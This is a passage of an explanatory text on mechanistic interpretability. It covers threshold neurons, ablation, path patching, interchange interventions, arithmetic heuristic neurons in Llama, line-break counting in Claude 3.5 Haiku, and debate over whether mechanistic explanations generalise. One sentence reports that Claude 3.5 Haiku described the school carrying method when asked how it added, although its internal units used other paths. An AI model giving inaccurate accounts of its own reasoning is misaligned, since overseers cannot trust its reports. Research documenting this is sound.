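Sometimes a neuron does produce part of the behaviour, but another takes over when we remove it. We can add such a backup to the same network. Let neuron R sit in a later layer and receive both x and P's activation:

R = ReLU(x − 0.3 − P)

y = P + R + 2Q − 0.5

While P works normally, R is always zero. Above 0.3, P equals x − 0.3 and cancels that term in R's input, and below 0.3 R's input is negative. A sweep would therefore suggest that R does nothing. But if we set P to zero, R becomes ReLU(x − 0.3), as P was, and the network's threshold stays at 0.667. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that P plays no part. The threshold moves to 0.85 only if we remove P and R together.

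*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) mentions backup components of this kind, normally inactive on a task, as one reason an intervention can give a misleading result. One way to find them is to record all the later neurons during the ablation and look for previously silent ones that become active. Another is to hold the later neurons at their normal activations, so that removing the neuron affects the output only through its direct connection. In the example, holding R at zero while removing P moves the threshold to 0.85. This measures what P normally does, whereas the ordinary ablation correctly shows that the network can work without P.

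### Activation and contribution

A neuron's effect on the output depends on its activation and on what the later layers do with it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure both at once, with a method they call CODEC. The simplest version of a neuron's contribution multiplies its activation h by the sensitivity of the output to it:

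contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

At x = 0.9, P has an activation of 0.6 and Q has an activation of 0.3, but the output is twice as sensitive to Q, so each contributes 0.6. A contribution can also be negative. In the invented lending network, neuron B has an activation of 1.0 at a credit score of 800 and contributes −3.0 to neuron C. A list of the most active neurons would include B without showing that B turns C off.

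This simple product can fluctuate a lot between similar inputs, so Melander and colleagues mostly used integrated gradients, which average the sensitivity over several steps from a reference value to the actual one. They applied this method to ResNet-50 and measured how much each channel (a convolutional filter's whole output) contributed to the winning category's score for 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels are therefore active for an image but do little to determine its category.

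They then trained another small network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and tested these groups by ablation. For the category "black widow", removing the 2% of channels most prominent in two groups greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and left other categories largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could still recognise black widows but little else. Across the 1,000 categories, groups based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably than groups based on activations. The same was true in a vision transformer, a different type of image network, though ablation worked less well there.

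The ablations matter because contributions are calculated from gradients, which describe only small changes. In the network with the backup neuron, for instance, R's pre-activation is zero at x = 0.667. Software normally treats a ReLU's slope as zero at that point, so the simple product gives P a contribution of 0.367, although removing P leaves the output unchanged. Melander and colleagues studied image categories and models of the retina, and had not yet used their method to analyse language models. To apply it to a threshold, one could plot each neuron's contribution across a sweep. At x = 0.667, P contributes 0.367 and Q 0.133, which together cancel the −0.5. P supplies most of the level needed to reach the threshold, but Q supplies two thirds of the slope there.

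### A later year in GPT-2

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is one of the most complete studies of a threshold in a language model, though it is over three years old and concerns a small model, GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined the two digits it predicted next. A sensible answer is above 32. Averaged over many sentences, the model's probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and declined 15 to 20 years later. If we vary the start year and track one candidate, such as 41, its probability is therefore high over a band of start years that ends abruptly at 41.

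To score the model, Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of all other years. The average score over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%, where 100% would mean that the model assigned all the probability to later years.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Hanna and colleagues created corrupted inputs by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. A part that normally promotes years after 32 will then promote years after 01, including many wrong ones. They used path patching, which sends the corrupted information along only a chosen route. For example, they could change what the MLP in layer 10 passes directly to the output without changing what it passes to layer 11.

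This showed that a few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to promote later years. Corrupting the direct route from MLP 10 to the output lowered performance by 56%, and corrupting its indirect route lowered it by 16%. For MLP 8 the figures were 14% and 39%, so MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues then tested these parts together as a circuit (the set of components and connections that performs a task). In a denoising test, they gave the corrupted year to everything outside the circuit, and the score was still 72.7%, close to nine tenths of the original. In a noising test, they gave the corrupted year to the circuit and the correct year to everything else. The score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on impossible years than on possible ones. Both results support the proposed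 mechanism.

They also patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately. Most made almost no difference, and none of those that mattered could perform the comparison alone. This is because each neuron promotes and suppresses years in a fixed pattern, which its activation only makes stronger or weaker, but the right pattern has a different shape for each start year.

Neurons with fixed output patterns can produce a moving cutoff when their outputs are summed. Suppose one neuron is always on and adds 1 point to every year above 30. Another switches on when the start year reaches 60 and subtracts 1 point from the years 31 to 60. For a start year of 30, the sum favours every year above 30. For a start year of 60, the two neurons cancel out for the years 31 to 60, so the sum favours only years above 60. In GPT-2, the combined output of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 roughly favoured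 later years, and adding more neurons made the cutoff sharper.

A pattern that looks suited to comparing years may contribute little to the network's performance. When Hanna and colleagues reduced the information entering the MLPs to two dimensions, the start years formed an arc from early to late, which looked like the structure a comparison would need. But removing those dimensions barely affected performance. A stronger method, which removes all information about the year that a linear formula can extract from the attention heads' output, lowered the score only to 64.7%. The model may represent the year in several forms, or the arc may be mostly a by-product.

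The circuit also explains some of the model's mistakes. Given a sentence in which an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, GPT-2 should predict an earlier year but predicts a later one. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to make this error. They left open whether the circuit compares numbers in a general way or looks up memorised lists of later years.

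*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited this task with a newer method. Goodfire trained a substitute network with 589,824 units to imitate GPT-2's MLPs while using only a few units at a time. Some units resembled the neurons Hanna and colleagues described. Others had very narrow response curves. One affected the prediction only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for a start year of 11, which looks more like a lookup than a comparison. One unit promoted even years when the start year was odd. Goodfire chose these units using a single sentence with the start year 1711, and the substitute network only approximates GPT-2, so the narrow curves are suggestive evidence that the model relies partly on special cases.

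### A price between two bounds in Alpaca

The tests so far show whether a neuron or circuit matters. An interchange intervention tests more specifically whether part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a proposed algorithm. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this test on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model's task was to output "yes" if a price lay between two stated bounds and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time.

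An interchange intervention goes as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and choose one of its variables, such as "the price is above the lower bound".
2. Choose the activations in the network that might hold this variable.
3. Give the algorithm and the network the same source input, and record the variable and the activations.
4. Give both of them a different input, the base, and replace the variable and the activations with the recorded ones.
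5. Check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many pairs of inputs. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so we can't distinguish them by their answers, but they predict different results when we swap their variables.

Suppose the base asks whether $7.00 lies between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source asks whether $5.00 lies between $3.00 and $9.00. One algorithm checks each bound separately. The price is above the lower bound in both inputs, so swapping that variable leaves the base's answer as no. Another algorithm finds the midpoint of the two bounds and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The swap replaces the base's midpoint of $4.00 with the source's midpoint of $6.00. The price is now $1.00 from the midpoint, within the base's limit of $2.00, so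 the answer becomes yes.

| Variable tested | Best accuracy in Alpaca | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price is above the lower bound, and price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms that check the bounds did far better than chance, and the other two did only slightly better. The first row scores a little higher than the second, probably because one variable is easier to find than two. Alpaca thus seems to compute two internal yes-or-no variables, each with its own threshold, and combine them into an answer. Wu and colleagues found these variables most clearly about a third of the way through the model's 32 layers, at positions in the text shortly after the price.

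The variables were spread across multiple neurons. Wu and colleagues searched for directions in the model's 4,096 activations at each position, and training adjusted the directions to maximize accuracy. Each variable needed about 5 to 10% of the available dimensions. A search this flexible might find a match that the model doesn't use, so they repeated it on an untrained network with random weights. Its accuracy reached 69%, hardly better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, directions found with one pair of bounds worked about equally well with another (0.94 and 0.95). They also still worked when irrelevant text came before the question and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

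Patching a direction can also produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose one neuron changes from 0 to 1 with the feature but has no outgoing connections, while another has a strong effect on the output but is always 0 without the patch. Neither contributes to the behaviour. Suppose we then patch the direction that weights the two equally. Copying the value along this direction from an input with the feature to one without it sets both neurons to 0.5. The output changes because the patch has activated the second neuron. Success on new prompts doesn't rule this out completely, since the same patch could work there too. A more direct test is to check whether the patched activations resemble any the model normally produces.

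According to Wu and colleagues, an accuracy of 100% would show that the algorithm correctly describes the model's causal structure, though perhaps not that it is the only correct description. A low accuracy doesn't show that the structure is absent, because the search may have missed it, and researchers can test only algorithms they have thought of. Since 2023, Huang and colleagues have used the same task in their work on unfamiliar inputs.

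### The end of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the previous two tasks, the prompt states the threshold as a number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a threshold that the model has to work out. Some text has a fixed maximum line width, and to predict where a line ends, a model must compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, " aluminum.", needs ten. The word doesn't fit, so Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts a line break. For this word, a break is correct once the count passes 40, but the threshold would be higher with a shorter word or a wider line.

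Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with directions that an automatic method had extracted from the model's activations. Ten of them had smooth, hill-shaped response curves for the number of characters in the line so far. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and at most counts two directions were active at once. Each direction responds like a filter, but none has an edge at the end of the line, because where the line ends depends on the document.

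Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. They removed the leading dimensions by ablation in an early layer and compared the result with removing random directions. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. They then kept the text fixed and swept the model's internal count, using the formula

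patched activation = original activation − average at the true count + average at count c

This is close to an ideal test of a threshold because it changes only the internal count, whereas varying the length of the line itself would also change the words in it. Altering just the six dimensions in three neighbouring early layers was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

Attention heads compare the count with the line width. Each head responds most strongly when the count is a certain distance below the width, and this distance varies between heads. One head alone gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes them. Late in the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee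 and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where a line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank them correctly about 91% of the time.

Their account also led them to a way to fool the model. Some of the heads that count from the previous line break instead attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though it didn't make the line longer. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and those with large effects mostly came from code. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads had larger effects, as we would expect if those heads help to produce the threshold.

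Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines, or how it treats words that it processes in several pieces. They also report that they made little progress at first, when they relied on patching and on predicting the count from activations, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Researchers need a hypothesis about what a part of the network represents before they can test it with an intervention.

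Work on openly available models has reproduced some of these findings. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found hill-shaped response curves for position in the line, and reports that automatically generated descriptions of the directions often left out their role in counting. It also reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that removing the directions for the character count from one layer had little effect at the usual line widths, but caused larger errors as the lines became wider. Testing only the usual widths would therefore have made those directions seem unimportant.

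## A worked case: neurons for arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) combined most of the steps described so far to explain how language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four had extra training on arithmetic, and newer models have since superseded them all.

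Each prompt consisted of a number from 0 to 300, an operator (+, −, × or ÷), a second number in the same range and an equals sign. Llama3 processes any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token (the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts), so it gives the whole answer in one prediction. The task suits a study of neurons because the two numbers are input features that an experimenter can set exactly.

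### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues didn't start with response curves. They first looked for the parts of the model that affect the answer, which avoids wasting effort on neurons like B in the invented lending network, with a clear threshold but no role in the decision. They patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, copying its activation from a random second prompt, such as 21 + 17, into the first. They scored each patch by its effect on the two answers:

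effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it. The answer to the first prompt is r (here 158), and the answer to the second is r′ (here 38). If a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, the effect is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

The results suggested that the first MLP layer processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions, a few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, and the MLPs in the middle and late layers use it there to produce the answer.

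To check that these parts are enough, the researchers fixed everything else at its average activation. They measured how well the correct answer did by dividing its logit (the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) by the highest logit of any token. Faithfulness places this ratio on a scale where 0 is the result of averaging out every component and 1 is the intact model:

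faithfulness = (ratio with only these parts − ratio with none) / (ratio with the whole model − ratio with none)

Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators. Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, and needed 20 attention heads, while the others needed six. The faithfulness ratio is 1 only when the correct answer has the highest logit, but it can be close to 1 when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the answers stay correct.

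A second test narrowed the search to particular layers. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the correct answer. In Llama3-8B, the classifier succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They then patched the neurons of these later layers individually and ranked them by effect. Keeping 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 across the 16 layers, was enough for high faithfulness on each operator. The sets for any two operators overlapped by only 54% on average, so they analysed each operator separately.

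### Plotting a neuron over both numbers

The first MLP layer has the simplest response curves. In Llama3-8B, it processes each number before any information arrives from the other, so sweeping one number is enough. One of its neurons switches on for numbers above 100, another responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and a third responds to numbers that end in 8.

In the later layers, the effect of one number on a neuron's activation can depend on the other number, so Nikankin and colleagues varied both and plotted each neuron's activation as a heatmap. Their main example is neuron 12439 in layer 24, which is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. If we hold the second number at 68 and vary the first, the neuron should be highly active when the first is between 218 and 248. With the second number at 20, that range should be 170 to 200. The thresholds at both ends of the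 range rise by one for every unit of the second number, so they form the edges of a diagonal strip on the heatmap.

Other rules produce different patterns. A neuron that responds only to the first number gives stripes parallel to one axis, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers gives a regular grid of dots.

A neuron in the two Llama models differs in one respect from the neurons described so far. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through the activation function and multiplies the results. It therefore has no single pre-activation whose zero marks the threshold, and it can form a band by itself. Suppose that earlier layers have already computed the result r, and that a neuron of this kind has the activation

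ReLU(r − 150) × (180 − r)

This is zero below 150, positive between 150 and 180, and negative above 180. An ordinary ReLU neuron given the same r could switch only once. The formula is invented, but it shows why a band in a Llama neuron needn't come from two earlier neurons that each have one threshold.

### What the neuron adds to the answer

The heatmap shows when a neuron is active but not how it affects the answer. To find that, Nikankin and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a neuron's output weights by the matrix the model uses at the end to turn its internal state into logits. This gives the amount that one unit of activation adds to each token's logit. If this amount is 0.1 for "158" and the activation is 3, the neuron adds 0.3 to the logit of "158".

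Neuron 12439 is active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a direct heuristic. Many neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers raise no sensible set of answers. The same is true of neuron 10226 in layer 16, which responds when both numbers in an addition are low, but the tokens it raises most include 922, 169 and 873. The researchers call these neurons indirect heuristics and suggest that later layers use their output. The logit lens can't confirm this, because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer.

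### Matching a neuron to a rule

With 3,200 neurons per operator, the researchers automated the reading of heatmaps. To test whether a neuron follows a rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", the procedure goes as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. If the neuron might be a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the amount the neuron's output weights add to the correct answer for that pair.
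3. Count the prompts that satisfy the rule, and call this number k.
4. Take the k prompts with the highest values from the first two steps.
5. Calculate the share of these that satisfy the rule. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron matches.

Of the subtractions using numbers from 0 to 300, 4,216 have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron matches the rule "result between 150 and 180" if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts have a result in that range, so up to 1,686 can be exceptions.

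Nikankin and colleagues had no list of correct labels to test the procedure against, so they chose the cutoff of 0.6 by checking examples by hand and balancing false matches against missed ones. This cutoff is more lenient for some rules than for others. Results from 150 to 180 make up about 9% of all subtractions with a non-negative answer, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 0.09, and a score of 0.6 is good evidence of a match. But half of all first numbers are even, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", and 0.6 is only a small improvement on that.

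The label is also a poor guide to where a neuron switches. A neuron that responded equally to every result from 140 to 190, and promoted them equally, would score about 0.61 on the rule for 150 to 180 and get that label, although both of its thresholds were 10 away from the label's. The procedure also tries only coarse ranges. As the researchers point out, a neuron that is active when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". We would have to go back to the heatmap to find the actual thresholds.

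### The families of rules

The researchers looked through heatmaps by eye and settled on five families. The first three can apply to either number or to the result.

| Family | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A value lies between two bounds | Subtraction results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A value leaves a given remainder when divided by a given number | Subtraction results divisible by 8 |
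| Digit pattern | Certain digits of a value match | Addition results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Equal operands | The two numbers are the same | Subtractions with the answer 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Division results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Range neurons have the most familiar response curves, with one threshold at each end of a band. Remainder neurons have periodic curves, so a neuron for results divisible by 8 switches on and off about 37 times as the result goes from 0 to 300.

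A neuron can match several rules. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 raises the ten numbers from 250 to 259 more than any others. Its labels for addition include three that describe much the same response: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit.

Overall, the procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator to at least one rule.

### How weak rules add up to one answer

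No single neuron of this kind identifies the answer, but a few together can. Suppose, to simplify, that four rules apply to 226 − 68, and that each adds 1 point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
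| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule fits dozens of numbers or more, but only 158 fits all four. If the first number rises from 226 to 227, the correct answer becomes 159. The neurons for the range and the tens digit stay on, while the neurons for even results and for a remainder of 3 switch off and others switch on instead. At every step of this sweep, the model's answer changes and a different set of neurons is responsible for it.

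Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order. They place it between memorising every problem and following a general method such as column subtraction. It seems to develop gradually. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at successive stages of training, more and more of the final neurons had taken on their final rules. Those already in place accounted for an average of 79% of what all the matched neurons contributed at each stage.

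### Removing the neurons for one rule

To test whether the model depends on these neurons as their labels suggest, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons that matched a rule to zero, one rule at a time. They compared 100 prompts that satisfied the rule with 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally answered correctly.

Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the prompts that satisfied the rule, and by less on the others. General damage from setting neurons to zero should affect both groups about equally, so the difference supports the labels.

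The model still answered most of the matching prompts correctly, and the researchers give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive for many prompts that satisfy their rule, so removing them changes nothing there. Other rules also support the same answer. In the table above, removing the range rule leaves 158 tied with 258, but if another neuron favoured results from 100 to 200, 158 would still score higher.

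A second experiment removed neurons for several rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules that the two numbers and the correct result satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. This is the strongest evidence for the labels, because the researchers could identify the neurons that mattered for a problem without running the model on it.

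### Why the model gets some answers wrong

Llama3-8B answered 96% of the subtractions correctly but only 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether it made mistakes because too few neurons matched a problem or because the matching neurons gave the correct answer too little support. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Together, those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer, which fits the second. All four rules in the table above could apply to 226 − 68, but if the range neuron was barely active and added 0.1 instead of 1, the correct answer's lead over 258 would shrink from 1 point to 0.1, and a small error elsewhere could reverse it.

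This is weak evidence, since the difference is slight and there were only 100 problems. The lower total may also be close to a restatement of the mistake, since a wrong answer means by definition that another token had a higher logit than the correct one. But the comparison is fairly good evidence that we can't predict mistakes just by counting the neurons that match a problem.

The older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, answered only 4% and 9% of the subtractions correctly. The researchers chose the important neurons using only correctly answered prompts, so their account of subtraction in these two models covers only a small minority of problems.

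### How much the labels depend on the researchers

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rules by what people can recognise. A neuron can therefore match only a rule that somebody thought of. The researchers found no clear pattern in the heatmaps of the unlabelled neurons. These neurons also affect the answers, and the researchers allow that these may follow rules nobody has recognised.

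On the other hand, a long list of rules makes a match easier to find. The remainder family alone contains 83 rules for each number and 83 for the result. Running the same procedure on neurons that don't affect arithmetic would show how much of the 91% comes from the size of the list.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) examined how stable the labels are. They applied the same procedure, again with a cut-off of 0.6, to neurons that three Llama-3 models use for bare sums, word problems and computer code alike. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of these neurons fell into exactly the same families in all three formats. Exact agreement is a strict criterion for neurons with several labels each, and between any two formats the sets of families overlapped by 75% on average. The labels are therefore far from arbitrary, but testing a neuron in one format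 is not enough to describe it fully.

The rules may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. All four original models read a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) plotted neurons against the individual digits of the two numbers rather than their whole values. Many responded to particular digits or ranges of results, much like the neurons in the original study, although the paper calls this small check preliminary.

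### The same neurons as waves

A more serious challenge is that a different set of descriptions can fit similar neurons. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 share a position.

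They then modelled the pre-activations of important neurons in GPT-J as sums of straight lines and cosine waves in a, b and a + b, where a and b are the two numbers. A term for one wave in the result looks like this:

c × cos(2π(a + b − d) / T)

T is the period, c is the height of the wave and d is the position of a peak. With T = 2, the wave separates even results from odd ones. With T = 10, it peaks at results with a particular last digit. With T = 100, it is high over a broad range of results. These patterns resemble rules for remainders, digits and ranges.

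Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed the others at their averages. Replacing the pre-activations of the kept neurons with the fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance. They conclude that the models add by rotating positions on circles, like the hands of a clock, so what look like separate rules would be parts of a single method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives a similar account of Llama 3.1 8B, which finds the month six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 with numbers on circles.

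A longer sweep can help decide between the two descriptions. If a neuron followed a single wave with a period of 100 and was active for results from 150 to 180, it would also be active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Neuron 12439 is active in only one band, so a single wave doesn't describe it, though a sum of several waves and a line might. Sums of numbers below 100 reach only 198, which makes it hard to see whether a pattern repeats every 100.

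Both accounts may be partly right. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step where the model combines the positions of a and b into that of a + b. They also found that the circles for the result mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they accept that the clock could be one of several methods a model uses together.

### Operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made similar plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has also since replaced, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their operand plots show activity at the equals sign for 10,000 prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Because many neurons are polysemantic, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers and plotted its units instead of neurons. The substitute is similar to the one Goodfire trained for GPT-2 but has 30 million units. They call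 these units features, but "learned units" avoids confusion with input features.

For 36 + 59, the learned units formed two main paths. One used approximate sizes, with units for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a unit for sums near 92. The other used last digits, with a unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a unit for sums ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. This looks much like a range rule combined with a digit rule. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

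The unit for 6 and 9 is an intermediate step, and a short calculation shows why a network needs one. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z is a contribution from the first number plus a separate contribution from the second. Then

z(6, 9) + z(7, 8) = z(6, 8) + z(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the neuron is on for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the left side is positive, so it must also be on for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. It can't respond to all the sums that end in 5 and to no others. An earlier layer first has to detect particular pairs of digits, and a later neuron can then combine those that lead to the same last digit.

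The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues treat what they find in it as hypotheses to test by intervening in the original. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nikankin and colleagues studied the model's own neurons, so they did not have to confirm that findings from a substitute held in the original.

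An operand plot also covers only the problems on its axes. When Lindsey and colleagues looked at ordinary text, the unit for 6 and 9 was active where no sum was written, such as in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

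## The argument that mechanisms generalise better than correlations

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the learned unit for 6 and 9 did the same job in dating a journal as it did in sums. Many researchers expect mechanistic explanations in general to carry over in this way. An account of how the parts work should hold on inputs that nobody used in building it, whereas a correlation between inputs and outputs may not. The argument for this has four steps:

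1. Data constrain a rule fitted to a network's behaviour only where somebody sampled that behaviour.
2. The network's weights and biases stay the same on every input.
3. A mechanistic explanation describes what those weights and biases do.
4. So the explanation should hold on new inputs, including those on which the fitted rule fails.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook defend the conclusion on grounds of safety. Nobody can test an image network on every possible image, so to anticipate its failures we need to know how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests, but that it became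 easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

The example shows that a mechanism can explain a failure, but it is weaker evidence that mechanisms predict failures better than correlations do. Kästner and Crook don't say that anyone predicted this failure from the neurons before seeing it, and a tester who happened to photograph a labelled apple would have found it without examining them.

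### How far each step holds

The first step is right, but the form of a fitted rule matters as well as the data. Suppose an analyst records the lending network's decisions for applicants with debt payments of 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, and finds thresholds of 620 and 670. A straight line through these points gives a threshold of 570 + 50d, where d is the debt payments in thousands of dollars. The line correctly predicts a threshold of 595 for payments of 500 dollars, which aren't in the record. A fitted rule can therefore work on new inputs if it has the right form, but the analyst can't tell from the record how far the line holds.

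The second step is true of any trained network until somebody trains it further. But it doesn't favour one kind of explanation, because the network's function from inputs to outputs is as fixed as its weights. The weights have an advantage because an analyst can have the complete, finite list of them, and that list determines the output for every input. A record of behaviour almost never covers every input.

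The third step is the weakest. The complete list of weights predicts every output, but it only restates the network. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, accept that one could write out a language model as a single giant function, but consider this description useless by itself for explaining what the model does in a specific context. An explanation has to leave out some details, and how well it works on new inputs depends on which ones.

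Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a kind of compression that helps people understand. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's over some distribution of data. The second standard is much stricter, but it still depends on the distribution, so an explanation can meet it on one set of inputs and fail it on another.

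In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph or so. A short explanation can keep the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. Unfamiliar inputs are often such cases, so the explanation may fail on the inputs where mechanisms are supposed to generalise better than correlations.

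Kästner and Crook reply that an abstract description is often enough, because the same patterns recur many times within a network. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 depend on about 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers who studied them could describe their algorithm in a few sentences. That description explains how the neurons find curves, but no one would expect from it that barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activations by several standard deviations.

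Causation gives a better reason than fixed weights to expect an explanation to generalise. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, equates causal explanation with predictions that still hold when spurious correlations disappear. The drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use patients' headaches to predict that their symptoms will ease, but this prediction fails if they take a painkiller, which stops the headaches without bringing the symptoms back. A prediction based on dopamine still works. Finding out which predictions hold requires intervening, and the evidence covers only the kinds of intervention that have been tried.

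### Intervening is one thing and looking inside is another

People who compare mechanisms with correlations often take "mechanistic" to mean causal and "black-box" to mean correlational. These are two separate distinctions, and all four combinations exist:

| | Inputs and outputs only | Activations and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Fitting a rule to past decisions | Training a classifier to predict a property from activations |
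| Intervening | Sweeping one feature and recording the network's answer | Ablation, activation patching, interchange interventions |

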